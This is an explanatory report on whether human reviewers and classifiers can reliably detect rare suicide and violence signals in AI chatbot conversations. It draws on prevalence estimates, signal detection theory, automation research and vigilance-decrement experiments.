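# Can human reviewers catch rare crises in AI conversations?

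## What people who read AI conversations for crises are asked to do

People use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for schoolwork, programming and cooking, but some also tell the chatbot that they want to die or that they mean to hurt somebody. The companies that run chatbots, and some of the clinics and schools that offer them, therefore assign staff, called reviewers, to read some of the conversations and act when someone seems to be in danger. Nearly all the conversations a reviewer could read are harmless, and the reviewer's job is to notice the few that are not.

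AI companies also pay people to read chats for other reasons. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described people who read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. These readers may come across someone in danger, but they are not asked to look for such people. Reading chats for crises is fairly new. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company did not yet search conversations for self-harm or distress, although disturbing conversations were already taking place.

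### Crisis signals

A crisis signal is something in a conversation that shows a person may soon seriously harm themselves or someone else. The term covers suicide, self-harm (deliberate injury, with or without a wish to die) and violence against others. It doesn't cover ordinary sadness, anger and stress, which are far more common and which people often express in similar words.

Some signals are explicit, such as when a person names a method or a date. Others are clear only to a reader who knows the context. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) classifies as suicidal a message that begins "I don't want to be here anymore." Read alone, that line could be a complaint about a job or a town.

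Many signals of suicide risk are indirect. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) describes people expressing suicidal thoughts through metaphor, sarcasm or faint cues. It also cites an older clinical finding that 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. This evidence comes from social media and clinics, so applying it to chatbots is an inference. People may be franker with a chatbot. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell a therapist, her parents or her best friend. In a case like hers, the chat log is the only place anyone else could have found the signal.

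A dangerous message need not mention death or injury. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and says enthusiastically that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. But people often write about violence for innocent reasons, such as asking about the news, studying history, writing thrillers or venting. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that someone with real plans may never state the target, the means or the timing.

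Some signals only show up across several messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary unless they are read alongside earlier signs of distress, sometimes from a different conversation. A question about the dose of a common medicine could be one such request. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on judging chatbot safety by trajectories rather than end points, reports that a minority of users appear to drift over days or weeks into delusion or a suicidal crisis, rarely with a single tipping point. Whether a reviewer can notice these signals can therefore depend on how much of the history is on the screen.

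### Four ways to organise the reading

In the most intensive arrangement, a reviewer reads every message, including the long harmless stretches, either live or soon afterwards. The reviewer has minutes or hours to respond, and can interrupt the conversation or phone the user if the organisation knows who they are. Reading every message takes so much labour that this arrangement suits small groups of known people, such as participants in supervised clinical trials of therapy chatbots.

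At large companies, a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, first scans conversations and flags anything suspicious for human review. OpenAI says its reviewers see the flagged content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. A reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or find a violation that leads to a ban. The company notifies the police when it judges a threat to others imminent and credible. But in August 2025 it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. It has since added alerts to parents and to contacts whom adult users nominate, and it aims to have a person check each alert within an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

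One hour is a target, and the team may have more to review than it can manage. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

Auditors don't face that time pressure. They take a sample of finished conversations, days or months old, and check how the chatbot and its detectors behaved. By then it is usually too late to help the person in the transcript, but an auditor can get the detector fixed. An audit can also cover conversations that the detector did not flag, which a reviewer working from a queue never sees. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 conversations with a therapy chatbot named Ash, used this design with a language model as the judge. The model was told that the original system might or might not have flagged the transcript, and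 was asked for an independent verdict.

The weakness of auditing is that it relies on sampling. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a crisis signal, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none. Auditors who want to study crises therefore usually have to search for them, and they miss any that the search tool misses.

Finally, a company can wait for someone to report a crisis. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a suicide and self-harm protocol that provides for user reports and third-party referrals, after which staff assess how specific and imminent the risk is. The reviewer starts with whatever the reporter sends. How soon the review begins depends on when the reporter notices the crisis, and a person who is alone with a chatbot may have nobody who would notice. A report can also fail to get a useful response. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user who spent about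 three weeks in a paranoid spiral, wrote to OpenAI repeatedly and got generic replies, Fortune (2025) reported.

### How rare the signals are

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, or about one in 670, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Neither figure includes threats to other people.

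Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied the user figure to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gave no new estimate of the share. If the share had stayed the same, the number would have been about 1.35 million people a week.

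A reviewer who read randomly chosen ChatGPT messages at ten seconds each would go about five and a half hours, on average, between signals.

The share of crises depends on whether one counts users, conversations or messages. If a user sends 200 messages in a week across 20 conversations, and two messages in the same conversation are suicidal, the share is one in one for users, one in 20 for conversations and one in 100 for messages. Figures per user therefore tend to be the highest and figures per message the lowest, though a few very long crisis conversations can change this order.

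OpenAI's two numbers use different definitions as well as different units, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a meaningful result. The user figure requires explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. If the definitions matched, the average affected user would have to write one suicidal message a week for every three messages of any kind that the average user writes. That seems implausible, and the message figure's broader definition probably explains much of why the ratio is so high.

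The estimates are also fairly uncertain. OpenAI warns that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in every 2,000 would produce a raw share of 0.05% even if nobody had written anything suicidal.

The newest evidence on the share of conversations that involve mental health comes from McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection for *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*. They found that 0.21% of conversations involved a real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, while 4.90%, 23 times as many, touched on mental health at all. The share with a crisis signal should be lower than 4.90% and may well be lower than 0.21%, because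 both figures cover mental-health talk in general. Conversations in a public collection may also differ from private use. The large gap between the two figures is a good reason to ask for the definition before quoting any percentage in this field.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Prevalence is the share of the items a reviewer sees that contain a crisis signal. If 10 of 10,000 conversations contain one, the prevalence is 0.1%. If a classifier scans all 10,000 and flags 8 of those 10, it has 8 hits and 2 misses, and its hit rate is 80%. If it also flags 100 of the 9,990 harmless conversations, those are false alarms, and its false alarm rate is about 1%.

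The review queue now holds 108 conversations, and 8 of them are real crises. Precision, the share of flags that are real crises, is about 7%, even though the classifier leaves 99% of harmless conversations unflagged. OpenAI compares its detectors to medical tests for rare diseases, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The prevalence in the reviewer's queue is 7%, because the classifier has already removed most of the harmless material. If the reviewer recognises 6 of the 8 real cases, the reviewer's hit rate is 75%, but the whole system's is 60%, since 2 of the original 10 people never reached the queue. Even a perfect reviewer could not have raised the system's hit rate above 80%.

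Measured precision varies widely and depends largely on how common the signals are, so a detector's precision is hard to interpret without the prevalence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, people checked the messages a machine had marked and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages (85%) but only 82 of 133 violent ones (62%). Many participants in that study had talked about harming themselves or others, so signals were probably much more common than in everyday traffic. The classifier that McBain and colleagues built had a hit rate of 87%, a false alarm rate of 5% and a precision of 67% in their test sample. At the same hit and false alarm rates, its precision would fall below 2% on traffic in which one conversation in 1,000 was relevant.

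### Seeing, judging and acting

After a death, people ask whether the company "caught" the danger, which could mean that someone saw the signal, that they judged it serious, or that someone acted on it.

Reviewers can miss a signal because the classifier didn't flag it, because they skimmed past the important line, or because it was in last week's conversation. They can also read every word and wrongly decide that the user is venting or writing fiction. Even if they see the signal and judge it correctly, they may have no authority to act or no way to reach the person. The losses multiply, so if reviewers see 90% of signals, judge 80% of those to be serious and get something done about 70% of those, about half of the signals lead to action.

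Software can also respond without anyone reading the conversation. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude's consumer app that shows a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide. A needless banner barely inconveniences a novelist, so the company can tolerate many false alarms. A mistaken call to the police can do more harm, so a reviewer who can make one has reason to demand stronger evidence.

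### What "reliably" could mean

Measuring how often a reviewer catches a crisis requires knowing which conversations really contained signs of one. One standard is the judgment of other careful readers, but they do not always agree. Two reviewers working with McBain and colleagues answered the fairly easy question of whether a conversation concerned mental health, and they gave the same answer on 94% of 370 conversations. Such high agreement was easy to reach by chance because most of the conversations plainly had nothing to do with mental health. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but they were judging whether the reply was desirable, which is a different task from judging whether the user was in danger.

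The other standard is what happened to the person afterwards, which asks too much of a reader even though it sounds more objective. Many people who write about suicide never attempt it, and some who attempt it give no sign of it in what they write. Even depressive symptoms, a milder condition, are hard to detect from chats. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) reports that a model using 187,093 conversations predicted them with a score of 0.591, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. A reviewer can fairly be blamed only for missing something the user wrote.

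A hit rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since a reviewer who escalates every conversation will catch every crisis. The instructions for the judge in *Beyond Simulations* call false positives "deeply harmful", because a distressed person who is not suicidal may find a flag jarring and feel misunderstood. If a reviewer correctly flags a Monday message on Thursday, an audit counts it as a hit, but the flag may come too late to help the person who wrote it.

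To be useful, a claim that reviewers are reliable would have to give the share of explicit and of veiled signals they catch within a stated time and at a stated false alarm rate. It would also have to hold for the last hour of a shift as well as the first, and count the signals that never reached the queue. OpenAI's account of its enforcement process and its description of Trusted Contact both present trained human review as a safeguard, but neither gives a hit rate for the reviewers.

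## What theory predicts when the signal is rare

A reviewer who escalates at the faintest hint will catch more crises but also raise more false alarms than one who waits for an explicit plan. Signal detection theory is the standard account of this trade-off. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists then applied it to many tasks in which a person must decide from ambiguous evidence whether something is there. It includes a formula for how much evidence an observer should demand when signals are rare.

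A separate theory, which began with a short 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, concerns people whose job is to oversee an automatic system. Both theories predict that people who review AI conversations will have trouble, though for different reasons.

### Two overlapping distributions

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains signal detection using glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In its simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. An eye with a reading of 45 must be diseased, but one with a reading of 25 could be healthy or diseased. A doctor who has only the pressure reading must pick a cut-off, say 30, and treat every eye at or above it as diseased. The doctor will then misdiagnose some healthy eyes as diseased and miss some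 diseased ones.

For a reviewer, the counterpart of eye pressure is how strongly a conversation suggests danger. Most harmless conversations suggest little, but a thriller writer's may look alarming, and a person close to suicide may write something flat and ordinary. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives a similar example with faces, where a scowl may mean a threat or just concentration. Reducing a whole conversation to one number is a simplification, but the reviewer does have to make a yes-or-no decision.

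Discriminability, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the groups coincide and the watcher can only guess. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a watcher with a d′ of 2 who puts the criterion, or cut-off, halfway between the averages has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. Moving the criterion changes both rates but not d′.

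Swets and colleagues also imagine a radiologist who calls for further tests whenever the chance of breast cancer exceeds 5%. The radiologist catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarms 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a 2% cut-off, the radiologist catches 95 cancers and alarms 50 healthy women. The radiologist's skill, as measured by d′, is nearly the same at both cut-offs (1.68 at 5% and 1.64 at 2%), though someone who saw only the hit rates might think it was higher at 2%.

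The same problem arises when a reviewer's hit rate falls during a shift. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that such a fall could mean the watcher has become worse at telling signals from noise, or has started to demand more evidence. False alarms should rise in the first case and fall in the second. But if there were hardly any to begin with, they cannot fall much further, and the two explanations become hard to separate. The difference matters to an employer because rest might help a tired reviewer, while one who has become too strict may need different instructions.

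### How much evidence to demand

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how often it appears when the signal is present, divided by how often it appears when the signal is absent. In the glaucoma example, a pressure of 30 is about twice as common among diseased eyes as among healthy ones, so its likelihood ratio is about 2. A message with a likelihood ratio of 100 is 100 times as common in crisis conversations as in harmless ones.

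When crises are rare, even evidence that multiplies the odds of a crisis by 100 can leave one unlikely. If one conversation in 1,000 is a crisis, the odds that a given conversation is one are 1 to 999 before anyone reads it. The evidence raises them to about 1 to 10, so the conversation is still probably harmless.

Whether the reviewer should say yes anyway depends on what the outcomes are worth. Saying yes gains the value of a hit and avoids the cost of a miss if the crisis is real. If it is not, saying yes incurs the cost of a false alarm and forgoes the value of a correct rejection, which means leaving a harmless conversation alone. Weighing these by the odds gives the smallest likelihood ratio at which yes is the better answer, where p is the prevalence:

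β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) / (value of hit + cost of miss)]

As p falls, the first bracket grows, which raises β and makes a rational watcher more reluctant to say yes. When missing a crisis is very harmful, the second bracket shrinks, which lowers β. The table applies the formula to a watcher with a d′ of 2. "Stakes" means how much more it matters to judge a crisis correctly than a harmless conversation.

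| Prevalence | Stakes | β | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | equal | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | equal | 99 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | equal | 999 | 0.7% | 0.0004% |
| 0.1% | 100 times | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 times | 1 | 84% | 16% |

The watcher in the fourth row misses more than 99% of crises, despite never losing attention and making the best possible decisions under the formula's values. Those values are wrong for suicide. But in a million conversations, the watcher in the last row would raise about 158,500 false alarms to catch about 840 of the 1,000 crises.

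The watcher in the table cares just as much about catching each signal when signals are rarer. The radiologist who acts on a 5% chance of cancer is in effect treating a cancer as 19 times as important to get right as a healthy breast, and that threshold stays the same at any prevalence. But the same shadow on the X-ray is less likely to be cancer in a population where cancer is rare.

Different responses also need different cut-offs. Swets and colleagues suggest using two or three at once when the possible actions range in severity, so showing a helpline banner can have a lower β than calling the police.

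Real people probably don't follow the formula this closely. Swets and colleagues put thresholds in practice at likelihood ratios between about 1/5 and 5, so a β of 999 is far outside that range. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people set their criterion badly because they misjudge how common targets are, what the outcomes are worth, or how similar targets and decoys look. Reviewers could easily make all these mistakes, especially if nobody tells them how many of their past flags were real.

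The stakes are also hard to pin down. Herzog observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (2016) that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to say how they weigh harms against benefits, or unaware that they do so. A company that tells reviewers to "use judgment" leaves each of them to decide how to weigh missed crises against needless escalations. Their own incentives may then influence that decision, such as wanting to avoid complaints from a manager about escalating too often.

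Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) note in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the standard theory sorts events into signal and noise, with no overlap. This fits a tumour better than a message such as "I don't want to be here anymore." Readers may disagree about that message because danger is a matter of degree. If so, a single hit rate depends on an unstated decision about where danger begins.

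### A filter followed by a reviewer

For a reviewer working from a queue, p in the formula is the prevalence in that queue, so the classifier's threshold affects how the reviewer should behave.

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 are crises. A classifier has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and reviewers spend two minutes on each flag. The company worries about the 100 crises the classifier misses, so it lowers the threshold.

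| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's hit rate | 90% | 98% |
| Classifier's false alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Flags | 10,890 | 50,930 |
| Flags that are real crises | 900 (8.3%) | 980 (1.9%) |
| Reading time | 363 hours | 1,698 hours |
| Reviewers' hit rate | 80% | 70% |
| Crises found | 720 | 686 |

Reviewers can only find crises that the classifier flags, so lowering the threshold raises the most they could find from 900 to 980. Yet they read more than four times as much and find 34 fewer crises than they did at the higher threshold.

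This second result depends on the assumption that the reviewers' hit rate drops from 80% to 70%. If it stayed at 80%, they would find 784 crises, and the change would have worked. Each of the extra 64 would take about 21 hours of reading, which a company might well consider worthwhile. The break-even point is a hit rate of 73.5%.

The new queue contains all 900 crises from the old one, so if reviewers catch only 686, they must miss at least 34 people they would previously have caught.

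Signal detection theory offers one way this could happen. The old queue has 11 harmless conversations for every crisis and the new one has 51, so a rational reviewer who weighs misses and false alarms the same way in both would require 4.6 times as much evidence before calling a conversation a crisis. For a reviewer with a d′ of 3, that alone would cut the hit rate from 80% to about 63%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the classifier found the added harmless conversations less alarming, and many of them may be easy for a person to dismiss. People also adjust less than a rational reviewer would. But the drop could also be larger, because reviewers might stop taking flags seriously after so many false ones, or might rush, since a team held to the original 363 hours would have only 26 seconds per flag.

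Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, developed the general theory behind this problem by treating an automatic monitor and a person as a single detection system in which both receive partly the same noisy evidence. Designers usually choose the threshold that gives the machine the best balance of hits and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold is not the best one for the pair, and that choosing it with the person's workload in mind could improve their combined performance a lot.

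A stricter filter isn't necessarily better. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a flight-control task while an imperfect alarm warned them of possible collisions. When the alarm gave four false alerts for every miss, the pilots complied with it less, but their accuracy and their performance on the flight-control task improved. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that extra false alarms can be justified because misses are so serious. But roughly half of the aircraft in their experiments were real conflicts, so the result is weak evidence about a queue in which 98% of the flags are false.

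### Bainbridge's argument

Signal detection theory treats the watcher's ability as given. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can gradually reduce that ability. Her examples came from industrial plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and an operator stood by for emergencies.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. The operator has to check that the automatic system is working, and take over or call a supervisor when it isn't.

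Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to the checking. Citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth's studies of vigilance, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator therefore needs an alarm, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

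If a company installed a computer because human judgment was not good enough, an operator relying on that judgment cannot easily tell which of the computer's decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Taking over is no easier, because physical skills fade without use and people retrieve knowledge less well when they use it less often. Working knowledge also grows only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

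The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it, but someone called to an emergency has no time to do this. The emergency is likely to be unusual, since the automatic system would have handled a routine one. The operator therefore needs more skill than average, but has less because of a lack of practice.

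Her remedies had drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand briefly each shift or practise on simulators, but a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Artificially increasing the number of signals could help operators stay vigilant, but she warned against making the computer fail more often to achieve this, because operators would stop trusting it. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most spending on training.

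### Evidence from accidents and the extension to AI

Strauch's 2018 review, *Ironies of Automation*, reuses Bainbridge's title and applies her argument to later accidents. He had helped investigate several of them for the US National Transportation Safety Board. In three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, the pilots had relied on an automatic system to control the speed and failed to notice that the speed was wrong.

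A pipeline accident is closer to the work of a reviewer. In 2010 an oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms went off almost immediately in a control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators attributed them to a familiar, harmless cause, a gap in the flow of oil, and twice restarted the pumps. Supervisors who came to help accepted the same explanation. They learned of the break more than 17 hours later, when an employee at the site called. Reviewers who have dismissed dozens of flagged stories as fiction might make the same mistake with the next one.

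Strauch's cases show that the failures Bainbridge described happen, but not how often, because he chose the cases from accidents and so excluded flights on which the pilots noticed the problem. He also reports that accidents in aviation, chemical refining and nuclear power have become less frequent. In 1983 the United States commonly had two or three major airline accidents a year, but when he wrote his review, the most recent fatal commercial jet accident there had been in 2013. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Automation can therefore make a system safer overall even while making the remaining human job harder.

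Endsley (2023) argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that Bainbridge's problems all carry over to AI. Her central claim, which she calls the automation conundrum, is that the more reliable an automatic system becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to step in.

She added five ironies specific to AI. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, was based largely on the ChatGPT of early 2023 and is out of date. The conundrum does not depend on that irony and should become more serious as AI improves.

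Endsley also points out that people cannot easily see what a machine-learning system responds to, and that this may change when its developers retrain it. A reviewer who has learned which dangers a classifier tends to miss may therefore have to relearn them after an update, perhaps without knowing there was one. She says people tend to anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then look for information to confirm or reject it, so their opinion is not fully independent. She also cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between how aware people were of a situation and how aware they thought they were. If this holds for reviewers, their confidence that they would notice a crisis is weak evidence that they would.

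### Which steps apply to reading conversations

Bainbridge and Strauch did not write about reading text, and Endsley did not discuss crisis review. Applying their arguments to crisis review is therefore an inference, and some parts fit much better than others.

The half-hour limit is most relevant to reviewers who read every message, because they go long stretches with nothing to act on, as in a quiet control room. Someone working through a queue of flags has to make a decision every couple of minutes, which may be tiring or upsetting but is unlike watching a dial that never moves. In the invented example, real crises come along every 24 minutes on average under the original threshold and every 104 minutes under the lower one. "Impossible" is also a strong word even for the dial, since Skinner and Giesbrecht describe Mackworth's result as a drop in detection over time.

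Bainbridge's concern about emergency take-over applies only weakly to reviewing saved transcripts. A transcript doesn't change while someone reads it, the reviewer can go back to an earlier message or ask a colleague, and the work doesn't depend on manual skill. Bainbridge remarked that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure. A live reviewer who has to interrupt a conversation is more like the plant operator, and anyone who opens a long conversation in the middle needs time to catch up.

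The leftover tasks are a closer match. If software handles the clear cases, for example by showing a helpline, the reviewer is left with the ambiguous ones. These are harder than a random sample, and a reviewer who sees few plain examples may slowly forget what a typical crisis looks like. How fast this happens, if it does, depends on the mix of cases, since a queue with several real crises a day gives plenty of exposure.

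Even with regular exposure to cases, reviewers may get little feedback on their decisions. A pilot who flies badly sees the aircraft wander, but a reviewer who dismisses a real crisis may never hear about it, and one who escalates a case may not learn whether the person was in danger. Bainbridge's account of how knowledge develops suggests that years in such a job could add less skill than expected.

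Her question about who notices when the alarm fails applies here almost unchanged. When a classifier misses a crisis, the conversation never appears in the queue, so even an alert reviewer cannot notice it. Somebody has to look at conversations that were not flagged, which is a reason to audit random samples even though they contain so few crises.

The "impossible task" mostly does not apply when the company uses a classifier because there are too many conversations for people to read. A person who reads a flagged conversation carefully may then well judge it better than the software did, and has good reason to overrule it. Once a classifier judges individual conversations better than the reviewers do, a disagreement becomes more likely to be the reviewer's mistake, and a company that lets reviewers overrule the classifier could miss more crises than if it had followed the flags.

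## Experiments on people watching without help

A reviewer may catch a suicidal message at nine in the morning and miss a similar one at eleven, after two hours of reading harmless chats. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement. A reviewer may also miss the message at nine, fully rested, because crises are so rare. This is called the prevalence effect.

Most of the experiments on both effects used dials, tones, digits or pictures. Applying them to conversations is an inference throughout.

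### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew over the Bay of Biscay looking for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more of the blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter about tank crews and similar teams.

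Noyes describes Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, in which people watched a hand move round a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. A session lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and then declined more slowly. In later experiments with other tasks, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happened in the first 15.

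Detection declines over the course of a watch, but it doesn't collapse. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces three early curves from different laboratories. Detection dropped from about 85% to 75% in one, and from around 70% to just above 50% in the other two. These watchers missed between 15% and a third of the signals at the start, before they had time to tire, so preventing the decline would still have left many misses.

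Mackworth also found that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference, but a telephone call, a rest or feedback on their performance helped.

### Memory and pace

By the 1970s researchers disagreed about what declines during a watch. Some experiments showed a fall in discriminability (d′), and others showed only that people demanded more evidence before reporting a signal. Parasuraman (1979) compared the published tasks and found that d′ fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to judge each one against a remembered standard.

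He then tested this with sounds. Some people heard bursts of noise and had to report the ones that contained a tone, so they could judge each sound on its own. Others heard a tone every time and had to report the slightly louder ones, so they had to remember how loud the usual tone was. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in all four combinations of task and rate, as they would if everyone became stricter about what to report. But d′ fell only for people who had to remember the usual tone and heard 30 sounds a minute.

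Reviewers also have to remember a standard, such as their employer's idea of an "imminent" threat. But a reviewer who spends even ten seconds on each message reads only six a minute. If Parasuraman's pattern holds for text, reviewers should need stronger evidence to flag a message as a shift goes on, without getting much worse at telling danger from venting.

See, Howe and colleagues (1995) concluded that watchers lose discriminability in many more situations than Parasuraman had thought. They pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that discriminability fell in the vast majority. The average fall was 0.73 and the median 0.55, measured against the random variation in people's scores.

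They also separated physical signals, such as a brighter flash, from symbolic ones, such as the digit zero among other digits. Text is symbolic. When people had no standard to remember, the predicted loss for symbols was near zero at the slowest pace and about 0.5 at the fastest. When they had to remember one, a slower pace didn't help, and the predicted loss was slightly larger. A slow queue may therefore not help a reviewer who has to compare each chat with a remembered rule.

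Transcripts also differ from clocks because a message stays in view until the reviewer closes the conversation, while a double step is gone in a moment. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over a watch when the signal stays in view. However, a reviewer who is bored or behind schedule may close the conversation early.

### What declines during a watch

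Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued in 2016 that much of the apparent loss of d′ comes from how researchers calculate it in easy tasks, where false alarms are already close to zero.

Suppose a watcher with a d′ of 4 sees 200 harmless items in each half of a session. In the first half, the watcher catches 84% of signals and would raise a false alarm on about one harmless item in 740. In the second half, the watcher becomes stricter about raising an alarm, catching 69% of signals and raising a false alarm on about one harmless item in 4,300. The experimenter will probably count no false alarms in either half. Because only the hit rate appears to have fallen, the usual calculation gives a lower d′, even though the watcher can tell signals from harmless items as well as before.

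Thomson and colleagues used words in their experiment, which makes it more relevant to reading than most. People watched a series of words and responded to any that named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, a few named animals without four legs, which people sometimes responded to by mistake. When the researchers counted all the non-target words together, d′ seemed to fall over time. When they compared the four-legged animals only with the other animals, people had become stricter about when to respond but were no worse at telling the two apart.

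Fraulini and colleagues (2017), in *A critical examination of the research and theoretical underpinnings*, replied that this design is unsuitable for separating d′ from the criterion. *The vigilance decrement* accepts that a measured loss can be an artefact, but argues that rejecting the loss in every situation is unjustified.

Part of the difficulty is that a yes-or-no task yields only two numbers, a hit rate and a false alarm rate, when more than two things might have changed. In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people said yes at each strength, which produces an S-shaped curve. If watchers become stricter about saying yes, the whole curve shifts towards stronger signals. If they become worse at telling signals from non-signals, the curve becomes less steep. If their attention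 lapses, they sometimes miss even the strongest signals, and the top of the curve drops.

Among 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani found stricter criteria, more lapses and lower discriminability in the last part of the task than in the first. In *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2022) applied the same method to 553 people who had done a different task. They also found stricter criteria and more lapses, but no loss of discriminability. They suspected that McCarley and Yamani's participants had gradually forgotten the standard.

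*Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* reports an experiment designed to provoke a loss of discriminability, the ability to tell targets from non-targets. 356 people judged the gap between two small marks, surrounded by moving visual noise, 40 times a minute. Over time they became stricter about reporting a target and lapsed more often, but there was decisive evidence against a loss of discriminability. A reanalysis also traced one earlier study's apparent loss to a badly specified model.

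This newer work suggests that lapses and stricter criteria are the more likely causes of a decline, but it doesn't settle the question. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports a large fall in d′ over just 18 minutes among people who got no feedback. But lapses can distort d′, because its usual formula assumes that every answer is a response to what the person saw.

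The cause affects which messages a reviewer is likely to miss. A reviewer who has become stricter about what counts as a crisis may dismiss "I don't want to be here anymore" but will probably still act on a message that names a method and a date, while one whose mind has wandered can miss both.

### Why attention fails

The most popular explanation, resource depletion, is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental energy. As the supply runs down, people process each item less well, so their discriminability should fall. The experiments that found no such fall are evidence against this theory. McCarley's *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) also criticises it as "qualitative and vague". The theory is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify how fast the energy runs out or how much detection should fall as a result.

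Computational models avoid this by stating their assumptions as quantities. *Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* uses a model in which, on each trial, a person is either attentive and compares the evidence with a cut-off, or inattentive and guesses. Researchers can then estimate how often people are inattentive and where they put the cut-off, and see which changed. Detection clearly fell over time in that experiment. In the model, stricter cut-offs, lapses and a change in how people guessed accounted for the fall.

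Lapses fit the idea that people's minds wander, but that doesn't explain why they would wander more as a watch goes on. In their resource control theory, Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015 that people have as much mental capacity at the end of a watch as at the start, but more of it goes to other thoughts because their control over it weakens or they choose to relax it. On this view, the watcher isn't exhausted and could still do the job well.

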